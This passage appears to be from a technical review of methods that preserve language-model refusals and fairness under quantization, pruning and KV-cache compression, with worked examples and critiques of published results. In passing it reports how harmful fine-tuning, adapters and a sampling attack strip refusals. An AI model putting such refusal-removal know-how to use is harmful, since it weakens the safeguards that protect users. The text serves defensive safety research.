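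The method uses 4 bits for both the weights and the activations, the signals passing between layers. Activations are hard to quantize because a few of them are very large. Recent methods therefore multiply the weights by a matrix T and the inputs by its inverse before rounding:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

Suppose a layer multiplies inputs of 70 and 1 by weights of 0.1 and 0.7, for an output of 7.7. With 4-bit codes from −7 to 7, the input of 70 sets the grid spacing to 10, so the input of 1 rounds to zero and the output falls to 7.0. Dividing the first input by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves the unquantized output at 7.7. The inputs are now 7 and 1, which a grid with a spacing of 1 represents exactly. The weights of 1 and 0.7 round to 1 and 0.714, so the quantized output is 7.714.

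Wee and colleagues build on OSTQuant, a framework that learns such scalings along with rotations. They change only its loss, then round the transformed weights with GPTQ. They calibrate on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the calibration data include no set of harmful prompts.

T and its inverse cancel, so the transformation changes the model's behaviour only through the rounding errors that follow. The published pseudocode computes the copy's output from the transformed model without mentioning rounding. The loss would never change without rounding, so training presumably simulates it at that step.

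### The loss on a four-word vocabulary

For each calibration passage, the method compares the three models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). It uses two subsets of the vocabulary, each with K tokens:

- S_top contains the tokens that the safety-tuned model considers most likely.
- S_diff contains the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-tuned and pre-trained models.

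Within each subset, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The loss is

KL(p_tuned ‖ p_quantized) on S_top − α KL(p_pre-trained ‖ p_quantized) on S_diff,

with α = 0.75 and K = 500, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for LLaMA3.1. The first term pulls the copy towards the safety-tuned model, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained one.

Suppose instead that the vocabulary has four tokens, K is 2, and the models are about to answer a harmful request.

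| Model | Sorry | Sure | I | The |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pre-trained | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Quantized copy A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Quantized copy B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

S_top contains "Sorry" and "I". The safety-tuned model and both copies split the probability they give these two tokens in the ratio 0.75 to 0.25, so the pull term is zero for both copies. The term does not measure that copy A is three times as likely as the safety-tuned model to begin with "Sure", because "Sure" is outside S_top. With K = 500, such a likely token would normally be in S_top.

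S_diff contains "Sorry" and "Sure". After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 in the pre-trained model, 0.6 and 0.4 in copy A, and 0.8 and 0.2 in copy B. The divergence from the pre-trained model is 0.335 for A and 0.832 for B. Multiplying by −0.75 gives losses of −0.251 for A and −0.624 for B, so B scores better under this method.

### Why subtracting a divergence can be unstable

An exact copy of the safety-tuned model would have a loss of −0.815, lower than either A or B. But if the probability of "Sure" is then cut from 0.10 to 0.001 and the difference is added to "The", the pull term stays at zero and the loss falls to −3.46. Each further tenfold cut lowers the loss by about 1.4, with no limit.

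If both terms covered all four tokens, "Sure" would have a weight of 0.10 in the pull and 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 in the push. The push would still be stronger, so the small subsets are not the cause. The same happens for any token whose weight in the push exceeds its weight in the pull.

In an appendix, Wee and colleagues argue that the full-vocabulary loss with α = 1 is lowest when the quantized model exactly matches the safety-tuned one, because a KL divergence is never negative. The term they add therefore cannot fall below zero, but the term they subtract can grow without limit, so the argument fails.

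Their experiments on LLaMA3.1-8B show the instability. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test.

| α | Perplexity, full vocabulary | Perplexity, with S_diff | SafetyBench, with S_diff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.35 | 8.28 | 58.6 |
| 0.20 | 8.42 | 8.31 | 58.7 |
| 0.50 | 8.86 | 8.40 | 58.1 |
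| 0.75 | 10.68 | 8.41 | 60.1 |
| 1.00 | 69,031 | 8.43 | 59.0 |

When the push covers the full vocabulary, the model still works at α = 0.75 but is useless at α = 1. Restricting the push to the 500 tokens in S_diff kept perplexity stable at every weight tested, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem that the loss has no minimum. The model probably stays usable because the push acts on few tokens and the training can alter only rounding errors.

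### Results at 4 bits

The full-precision LLaMA3.1-8B scores 62.6% on SafetyBench. At 4 bits, OSTQuant scores 57.5% with its usual loss and 60.1% with the contrastive loss, a gain of 2.6 points. Wee and colleagues also tried a plain KL divergence from the safety-tuned model in the same framework, which scored 58.0%, so the gain over the best alternative is 2.1 points. For each model, the table compares the contrastive loss with the best of the other losses.

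| Model | Full precision (%) | Best other loss (%) | Contrastive loss (%) | Perplexity, other → contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 62.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 8.28 → 8.41 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 7.28 → 7.56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 8.18 → 8.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 7.07 → 7.42 |

The gains on the other three models are between 0.3 and 0.8 points. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about half a point, and the gain on Qwen2 could easily be due to chance. The LLaMA3.1 result may also overstate the gain, because its settings, α = 0.75 and K = 500, had the highest SafetyBench scores among the values tested on that model. At the other four values of α, the gain over plain KL was between 0.1 and 1.0 points.

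Perplexity rose on all four models. One likely reason is that the pre-trained versions predict Wikipedia text better than the safety-tuned ones (perplexity of 6.14 against 7.23 for LLaMA3.1), so moving away from the pre-trained versions makes prediction worse. Compared with OSTQuant, average accuracy on 11 general tasks rose by 0.2 points on LLaMA3.1 but fell by 1.1 on LLaMA2-7B, 0.6 on Qwen2 and 0.4 on Mistral.

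### What a multiple-choice test shows about refusals

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains questions in seven categories, including physical health, illegal activities, and privacy and property. One question asks which of four listed actions are safe ways to keep food from drying out in a microwave. A correct answer shows some knowledge of safety, but the question doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues say the test mainly measures understanding of safety issues, and they left out adversarial prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a model declines to choose an option, the scoring program picks one at random.

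The rankings also differ from what one would expect from a refusal test. In English, without worked examples, Llama2-chat-13B scored 62.7%, although its developers trained it extensively to refuse harmful requests. Vicuna-13B scored 67.6%, and flan-t5-xxl, an older model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, scored 74.2%.

Plain GPTQ broke this copy of LLaMA3.1. Its perplexity was 60.8, and it scored 24% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, which is about what random guessing gives. Its SafetyBench score fell to 36.6%, also about the same as guessing (36.7%). Wee and colleagues describe this fall as a catastrophic loss of safety, but a score from a broken model is weak evidence of whether it would have refused anything.

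Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the test predicts behaviour. They rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary requests, gave them to six models and judged the answers by hand. Across the models, multiple-choice accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of safe answers when the request listed the options, and at 0.91 when it was open-ended. Six models is a small sample. A safe answer here also usually means sound advice, such as how to use a microwave, so the result may not extend to requests for help with a weapon.

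*Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. General ability doesn't seem to explain the gain on LLaMA3.1, since the contrastive copy scored about the same on MMLU as the plain KL copy (62.7% against 62.3%). But the gain over OSTQuant was largest for privacy and property, at 8.4 points, which isn't where a restored habit of refusing would be expected to show most. The gain was 2.8 points for illegal activities and 1.2 for offensiveness. On offensiveness, the supposedly unsafe pre-trained model scored 69.4%, higher than the safety-tuned model's 56.8%.

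The contrastive loss may still preserve the quantized models' refusals of harmful requests. Testing this would require sending them such requests and counting how many they answer.

### Using harmful prompts directly

Q-realign, Tan and colleagues' method for repairing refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, uses harmful prompts, and its results include a count of harmful answers. It makes this repair during quantization, whereas Q-resafe patches an already quantized model.

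Tan and colleagues first run 500 harmless and 500 harmful instructions through the chat model as it was before fine-tuning. At each layer, they average the activations over the prompt's tokens and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The probe computes a score v·h + b for an activation h and classifies the prompt as harmful if the score is positive. The probes are more than 90% accurate at every layer.

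They then quantize the fine-tuned model layer by layer, adjusting only the scales of the channels and the thresholds at which large weights are clipped. The loss for each calibration prompt is

(1 − y)‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + yλ log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + b))),

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and hats mark quantized values. For a harmless prompt, only the first term applies, and it keeps the layer's output unchanged. For a harmful prompt, only the second applies, and it pushes the activation further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary. Before multiplication by λ, the second term is 2.13 at a score of −2, 0.69 on the boundary, 0.13 at a score of 2 and 0.007 at a score of 5. It can't fall below zero, so it doesn't have the contrastive loss's instability.

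The table gives results at 8 bits. In the runs with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. SST-2 is a test of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems from the first section.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before (%) | After (%) | Task accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
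| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SST-2 | 56.5 | 12.7 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 21.5 | 3.5 | 27.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, Alpaca | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

These improvements are large, though task accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Q-realign also did better than the other repair methods tested. Averaged over five proportions of malicious data from 0 to 20%, 7.6% of LLaMA2-7B's answers were still harmful after Q-realign, compared with 12.7% for the best alternative, which removes the safety prompt during fine-tuning and restores it in use. Q-realign took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

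However, the remaining rate ranges from 3.5% to 12.7%, and a developer who needs at most 5% has no setting that expresses this.

Stronger compression also makes the results harder to interpret. With 4-bit weights and unquantized activations, the LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca gave 13.6% harmful answers. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the rate fell to 2.9%, but accuracy on MMLU, the test used for the Alpaca runs, fell to 28.4%, which is close to guessing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate is meaningless because the model's answers had become less coherent. They saw the same when they calibrated on harmful prompts alone, which left nothing in the loss to preserve ordinary ability. A limit on harmful answers therefore needs to be paired with a requirement on ordinary ability, because a model can also meet the limit by losing coherence.

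Task accuracy measures part of that second requirement, but it does not measure over-refusal. A model could start refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, and still keep its scores on film-review and mathematics tasks.

The probe's score is only a proxy for whether the model refuses. Kadadekar found quantized models that still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally but had mostly stopped refusing. Q-realign's separation did come with fewer harmful answers, but a developer would still need to count the harmful answers directly.

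### A penalty on stereotypes

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, apply the same idea to social bias. They define fairness with a tolerance:

|μ(G_a) − μ(G_b)| < ε for every pair of groups a and b,

where μ is a measured outcome, such as accuracy on questions about a group. They also describe the method as adding explicit fairness constraints to quantization. But ε does not appear in the problem that the algorithm solves, which is

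minimize ‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖².

X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "She is good at math" and "He is good at math". The first two terms are GPTQ's usual reconstruction error. The third is a fixed penalty on the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and processes two sentences, one with "he" and one with "she". The first input is 1 for both sentences, and the second is 1 for "he" and −1 for "she". With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6. The first weight doesn't affect the gap, so it stays at 0.5. If the second weight changes to w′, the loss is 2(w′ − 0.3)² + 4αw′². When α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at w′ = 0.25, which reduces the gap to 0.5. When α = 0.5, it is lowest at w′ = 0.15, which reduces the gap to 0.3. Fair-GPTQ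 computes this correction from a formula, then rounds the weights as GPTQ does.

The correction takes place before any rounding. Proskurina and colleagues describe the penalty as measuring how much quantization changes the gap, but the formula penalizes the gap itself, including any part already in the original model. The method can therefore make a model less biased than it was before compression. It may also remove useful differences, such as those that help the model choose the right pronoun later in a sentence.

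The calibration data are 4,212 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The results below use α = 0.1 and 4-bit weights. UnQover consists of questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, and the score is the percentage of times the model chooses "Unknown" over a stereotype.

| Model | UnQover, original | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ | Perplexity, GPTQ → Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.6 | 33.3 | 58.9 | 5.88 → 6.29 |
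| Qwen-3-8B | 66.7 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 9.98 → 10.76 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1 | 14.0 | 26.7 | 7.37 → 7.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 34.6 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 10.83 → 13.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 7.59 → 8.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.9 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 5.65 → 6.28 |

The effect depends heavily on the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct gains 26 points over GPTQ, while its base version loses about one. LLaMA recovers most of what it lost under GPTQ but stays below the original model. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns the stereotypical sentence in a pair a higher probability, scores fall by only 0.7 to 2.7 points and remain between 59% and 67%, where 50% is neutral.

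The gains on Mistral-7B-Instruct seem real. When Proskurina and colleagues repeated the quantization five times with different calibration samples, UnQover accuracy averaged 49.0%, compared with 29.1% for GPTQ. Unrelated sentence pairs did not reduce bias, so the effect depends on the pairing.

A model could get a perfect UnQover score by answering "Unknown" to every question. Proskurina and colleagues partly address this by using questions from another test, BBQ, that include the answer in their text. On these questions, OPT-6.7B's bias score (zero is neutral) fell from 10.9 to 4.2 for nationality and from 3.4 to 1.9 for gender, but rose for disability and race.

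### Turning the penalty into a limit

Setting a minimum divergence from the pre-trained model would remove the contrastive loss's instability. Instead of subtracting this divergence in the loss, a developer could require it to be at least 90% of the safety-tuned model's own. In the four-token example, the safety-tuned model's divergence is 1.087, so the minimum would be 0.978. Copies A and B would fail, at 0.335 and 0.832. The copy that almost eliminated "Sure" would pass, but reducing that token's probability further would bring no benefit, because the constraint's multiplier falls once the divergence exceeds the minimum. The requirement would still constrain the distance from the pre-trained model rather than the quantized model's behaviour.

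*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors* shows how to make this kind of conversion for refusals.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) concerns steering vectors, which are directions that developers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. These can weaken refusals as a side effect. The paper's method sets two tolerances and uses multipliers to adjust two weights, which avoids tuning fixed weights for every vector and strength. One tolerance limits how much of the vector's intended effect may be lost. The other is set to zero and allows no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The problem is not convex, so the result may not meet the limits exactly.

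Safety is the objective there, and it gives way if the limits are tight. A developer compressing a model would more likely want the reverse, with safety as the limit. For Q-realign, the problem could be

minimize R(Θ) subject to H(Θ) ≤ 0.02 and O(Θ) ≤ O₀ + 0.01.

Θ stands for the quantization settings, and R is the reconstruction error on harmless prompts. H is the share of harmful prompts the model answers, O is the share of harmless prompts it refuses, and O₀ is the original chat model's value of O. The tolerances are 2% harmful answers and one extra percentage point of over-refusal. A developer could solve it as follows:

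1. Quantize every layer with the current multipliers, λ_H and λ_O, in place of the fixed λ. The probe term is the surrogate for H. The same term with its sign reversed, applied to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, can serve for O.
2. Generate answers to a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts, and count the harmful answers and the refusals.
3. Update λ_H and λ_O by the usual multiplier rule, using the counted rates.
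4. Repeat until both limits hold. If a multiplier keeps growing, the limits are probably out of reach at that number of bits.

At 40 minutes a pass, ten passes would take under seven hours, plus the time to generate answers. The prompt set would have to be larger than the 150 harmful prompts that Q-realign uses for calibration. With 150 prompts, the standard error on a true 2% rate is 1.1 points, compared with 0.3 points with 2,000 prompts. The rate may also jump, say from 5% to 1%, when λ_H passes some value. The procedure would then alternate between the two models, and the developer would keep the one with the 1% rate.

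Fair-GPTQ's penalty is harder to convert into a constraint, because a larger penalty doesn't always produce a less biased model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, UnQover accuracy was 33% with no penalty, 59% at α = 0.1 and 75% at α = 0.25, then fell to 40% at α = 0.5. If a developer required at least 70%, small increases from α = 0.1 would reach the target, but a step that overshot to 0.5 would miss it. The multiplier rule would then raise α further, even though a lower value meets the requirement.

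At α = 0.5, the penalized gap between layer outputs probably keeps shrinking, but the model also loses general ability, with accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning falling from 59.7% to 54.8%. Since Fair-GPTQ needs no retraining, the developer could more safely quantize the model at several values of α and keep the most accurate copy that meets the 70% floor.

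## Protecting the weights and channels that carry refusals

The methods in the previous section change what quantization optimizes. Other researchers restrict which parts of a model may change, on the hypothesis that a small, identifiable set of weights or channels produces refusals. A channel is one of the numbers in the vector that a layer receives or produces. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could protect or repair that set and compress everything else as usual.

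### How Q-resafe patches a quantized model

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a quantized model to recover its refusals. For each training prompt, the method generates one answer with the original model and one with the quantized copy, and labels the original's answer as preferred. This requires no human ratings, but if the original complied with a harmful request, the copy learns to comply too.

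The loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of answers:

−log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))]).

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other, π gives their probabilities under the model being trained, and π₀ gives their probabilities under the quantized model before patching. β is a hyperparameter, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When training starts, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of a harmful answer, the loss at β = 1 falls to 0.22. The loss cannot be converted into a rate of harmful answers.

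Chen and colleagues minimize it subject to

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB).

Q₀ holds the quantized weights. The correction is the product of two smaller matrices, A and B, and Quant rounds it to the same format as Q₀. The mask M is 1 for each weight that may change and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

The mask depends on each weight's SNIP score, which is the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it, averaged over calibration prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.2 both score 0.01. The mask includes the highest-scoring share τ of the weights, 60% by default. Because the scores shift as the weights change, the algorithm recomputes the mask every 1,000 steps.

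The published algorithm enforces this constraint only loosely. It masks A and B separately, but each entry of A affects a whole row of the product. In a 2×2 weight matrix, if A has entries a₁ and a₂ and B has entries b₁ and b₂, the weight in row i and column j changes by aᵢbⱼ. Adjusting a₁ to correct the top-left weight therefore also changes the top-right one, unless b₂ is zero. Weights that drop out of the mask also keep their earlier changes. As a result, the patched model can differ from Q₀ in more than a share τ of its weights.

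### What the mask contributes

The table shows how three quantization methods that include fine-tuning affected Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits. AQLM fine-tunes after quantizing, LLM-QAT trains the whole model with rounding, and QLoRA trains a small add-on to frozen 4-bit weights. The original model answered 0.3% of harmful requests and scored 6.65 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

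| Method | Harmful answers after benign data (%) | After harmful data (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5 | 77.4 | 6.40 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 71.2 | 6.71 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 85.3 | 6.40 |

With Q-resafe, the rate was 1.8% after benign data was used. After training on 100 harmful examples (the table's figures use 10), it was 13.6 percentage points above the original model's rate. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the original model's rate was 9.2%. Benign data raised it by 0.9 points with Q-resafe and by at least 11.5 points with the other methods.

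AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so Chen and colleagues skipped the preference training when they used it and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. They tested the models with an attack that varies how a model samples its words. At one setting, the original Llama answered 29.8% of harmful requests, the 8-bit AWQ copy 35.5%, the 4-bit AWQ copy 37.1%, and the 4-bit copy with protected weights 30.6%. If they protected the default 60% of weights, the protected copy averaged 11.2 bits per weight and would be larger than the 8-bit copy.

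Chen and colleagues also varied the share of weights that Q-resafe could update.

| Share updated | Harmful answers (%) | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |

In this test, the MT-Bench score was highest when every weight could change, contrary to Chen and colleagues' argument that leaving most weights alone preserves the model's general ability. The mask mainly saves time. In a separate comparison, DPO without a mask was about as safe as Q-resafe (1.5% against 1.6% on an LLM-QAT model, and 2.4% for both on a QLoRA model) but took three to eight times as long. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the preference training. The results also give little support to the idea that safety lies in a small fraction of the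 weights, since updating 20% of them left the rate at 13.9%.

The constraint on Q does not directly limit the model's behaviour. In the last row of the table, the unpatched model satisfies it exactly because its correction is zero, yet it answers 42.2% of harmful requests. With the same 60% mask, the patched model answers 1.8% of them at 4 bits, 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. A developer who needs at most 2% could test patched models with several shares of weights updated and keep the one that passes and uses the fewest resources, which here is the 60% update at 4 bits. The test would then enforce the limit, and τ would be a setting to tune.

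### Whether different prompts identify the same weights

If safety depends on a fixed set of weights, different collections of harmful prompts should identify roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten collections in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*. They measured overlap as the number of weights identified with all ten collections divided by the number identified with at least one. Using SNIP scores, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46 across four models. It fell to 0.15 to 0.26 when they removed weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions.

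This test is strict because a weight counts towards the overlap only if SNIP selects it for all ten collections. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no overlap, so SNIP does select some of the same weights consistently. But the overlap depends on the source of the prompts. With a method that selects whole neurons in Llama-3-8B, adding the tenth collection reduced the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it was the collection from a different source. A mask based on one set of harmful prompts could therefore miss weights that matter for other kinds of harm.

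*NeST* (2026) reports much more stable selection. It selects neurons using trained probes, and the selections overlapped by 90.2% on average when the harmful prompts came from different datasets. Stability may therefore depend on the selection method. Stable selection also doesn't establish that protecting those neurons preserves refusals. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on the similar question of whether freezing the selected parts preserves safety during later fine-tuning. Two studies found that it did, and one found that it did not.

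In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) score each weight by its importance for safety minus its importance for ordinary text. They measure importance by the squared gradient, add a similar score for fairness, and keep the top 60%, 40% or 20% of weights at 16 bits while AWQ reduces the rest to 4. With 20% protected, Llama-3.1-8B gave 4.8% harmful answers on one test and 6.7% on another, compared with 3.4% and 9.3% using SNIP, so neither method was clearly better. Plain AWQ hadn't made the model less safe on these tests (6.0% and 9.0%, compared with 6.1% and 9.7% for the original), so there was little damage to prevent.

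Al Hakim and colleagues' results in other languages are harder to explain. The original Llama gave safe answers to 15.2% of harmful prompts in Korean, the AWQ copy to 9.6%, and the copy with 60% of its weights protected to 66.1%. Keeping weights at their original precision should make a copy behave more like the original, but the protected copy gave safe answers more than four times as often. Something else may have changed, such as a general tendency to refuse, which none of their safety tests measures.

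### Restricting the direction of a change

Developers often adapt a quantized model by freezing it and training an adapter, a pair of small matrices like A and B in Q-resafe. The adapter can remove refusals even though the model's weights stay fixed. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) trained an adapter for a GPTQ copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, after which 83.65% of harmful requests succeeded.

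Le then applied SafeLoRA, which restricts the direction of the adapter's changes rather than which weights may change. It compares the safety-trained model with its base version to find a set of directions associated with safety training, then projects the adapter's changes onto them. For example, if a change is (3, 4) and the safe direction is the first axis, the projected change is (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the original and projected changes, here 0.6, determines whether SafeLoRA substitutes the projected version.

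The success rate fell to 0.19%, while the quality score for the summaries barely changed, from 44.39 to 44.07. SPLoRA, a variant that can also remove parts of the adapter, lowered the success rate to zero and the quality score to 42.88. Le took the safe directions from full-precision models and asked whether they still apply after 4-bit quantization changes the weights. They evidently worked well enough here, but this experiment repaired damage from harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether projection can restore refusals lost through rounding alone. The similarity threshold also sets no limit on harmful answers.

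### Reserving channels when a prompt looks harmful

Some pruning methods decide during inference which parts of a model to skip. Probe Pruning sends a small sample of the hidden states a few layers ahead, uses the result to estimate which channels matter for the current batch of prompts, and leaves the others out of the full computation. Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, introduced in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025), adds a check for harmful prompts to this method.

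They first record each channel's energy, the total squared size of its activations, on general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. For each new batch, the method then works as follows:

1. Run the probe and rescale the channels' energies to add up to 1, which gives a distribution p.
2. Compute the KL divergence from p to the recorded harmful distribution and to the recorded harmless one.
3. If p is closer to the harmful distribution, reserve places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then fill the remaining places by the usual importance score.
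4. Otherwise, fill every place by importance score.

With 1,000 channels, a pruning ratio of 30% and the default reserve of 30%, the method keeps 700 channels. On a harmful batch, it reserves 300 of those places and fills 400 by score. (The formula in the paper reserves channels when p is farther from the harmful distribution, which contradicts the description and is presumably a misprint.)

Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include the ones that produce refusals. The most active channels may also include some that only represent the topic, or that the model would need to answer the request. The check could also miss a lone harmful prompt, because the energies combine all 20 prompts in a batch.

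Patel and colleagues report up to 50% more refusals, in relative terms, than Probe Pruning for the same amount of computation. On Llama-2-7B-chat with 30% pruning, the refusal rate was 32% with random pruning, 38% with Probe Pruning and 57% with their method, a gain of 19 percentage points over Probe Pruning. On Gemma-3-12B, the relative gain was only 13%. Even in the best case, the model refused only 57% of the test prompts.

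On Llama, accuracy at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones rose from 62.4% to 74.1%, so the gain doesn't come only from refusing more prompts of every kind. The share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 31.3% to 25.4% in the results table, but from 35.3% to 21.6% in the text. These scores appear to measure agreement with the unpruned model's decisions, in which case they don't count that model's mistakes. The method guarantees that a certain number of channels survive on batches it recognizes as harmful, but that number doesn't show how often the model will refuse.

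### Why finer scales repair some models

As a language model processes text, it stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This key-value cache can take up most of the memory in a long conversation, so developers quantize it too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts, including 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. Its main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliant answers.

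At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals (95% confidence interval 11.8–19.5%), while its perplexity rose only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but an ordinary quality check would have caught Qwen's problem, because its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits.

The proposed explanation is again that outliers widen a shared rounding grid. Suppose the values in one outlier channel span 100, while those in a channel needed for refusals span 1. At 3 bits, the grid has seven steps of about 14.3 each, so nearly all the values in the refusal channel round to the same number. Giving that channel its own scale shrinks the steps to 0.14 and reduces the expected squared error by a factor of 10,000. But if the refusal channel spans 90, its own scale only shrinks the steps from 14.3 to 12.9, which reduces the expected squared error by 19%.

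The researchers turn this into a diagnostic called per-channel reduction. They quantize one layer at a time to find the one where quantization costs the most refusals. They then compare the losses when that layer uses one shared scale with the losses when each channel has its own:

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with one scale).

Mistral-7B lost 34.2% of its refusals when the most sensitive layer used one shared scale. Separate scales reduced that loss by 76.9%, to about 7.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, separate scales reduced the loss by 54.5%, from 68.8% to about 31%.

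The study distinguishes three types of failure:

- Outliers set a grid that is too coarse for the refusal channels. The reduction is above 70%, and finer scales should help.
- The refusal channels are themselves outliers. The reduction is below 30%, finer scales make little difference, and the developer should keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits.
- Refusals depend on many layers, and small errors in each of them add up. Repairing one layer isn't enough, whatever its reduction.

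The reduction was at least 50% in all eleven models, so the study contains no clear example of a model whose refusal channels are all outliers. Qwen-2.5-7B is at most a partial example. The table shows the share of refusals that three models lost with no repair, with the first two layers at 16 bits, and with a separate scale for every 64 channels.

| Model and cache precision | Reduction (%) | No repair (%) | Two layers at 16 bits (%) | Scale per 64 channels (%) |
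|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 54.5 | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 76.9 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 100 | 92.0 | 79.2 | 2.7 |

These results fit the explanation well. So does a 2-bit test in which the researchers rotated the keys and values before rounding to spread the outliers' energy over all the channels. Gemma's losses fell from 91.7% to zero and Mistral's from 80.2% to 47.3%, but Qwen's rose from 80.2% to 92.4%. If refusals in Qwen depend partly on the outlier channels, spreading that energy out would weaken the refusal signal.

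Other results fit the diagnostic less well. KIVI, a quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Qwen's losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%, although finer scales should help Qwen little according to the diagnostic. The researchers say that the 16 levels each channel gets at 4 bits are enough even for outliers, whereas they computed the diagnostic at 3 bits. DeepSeek-7B has a reduction of 87.5%, but at 2 bits KIVI recovered only 22.1% of the refusals the model had lost. Gemma's perfect score comes from very little data, since quantizing its most sensitive layer changed at most three refusals in a set of 63 prompts.

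### Models with refusals spread over many layers

The same layer-by-layer test shows how concentrated refusals are. Yi-1.5-9B lost more than 10% of its refusals when any one of 33 of its 48 layers was quantized to 3 bits. The same was true of 19 of 32 layers in Mixtral-8x7B, 12 of 32 in Mistral-7B and none of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Protecting every layer that matters for refusals in Yi would therefore mean protecting most of the model.

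Protecting layers is less effective in such models. Keeping Mistral-7B's three most sensitive layers at 16 bits reduced its losses only from 15.2% to 13.7%. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits to reduce its losses from 43.8% to 6.9%, which increased the cache's memory by 47%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, protecting two of the 28 layers was enough and added only 7%. The idea that refusals depend on a small part of the network fits Qwen well but doesn't hold for all models.

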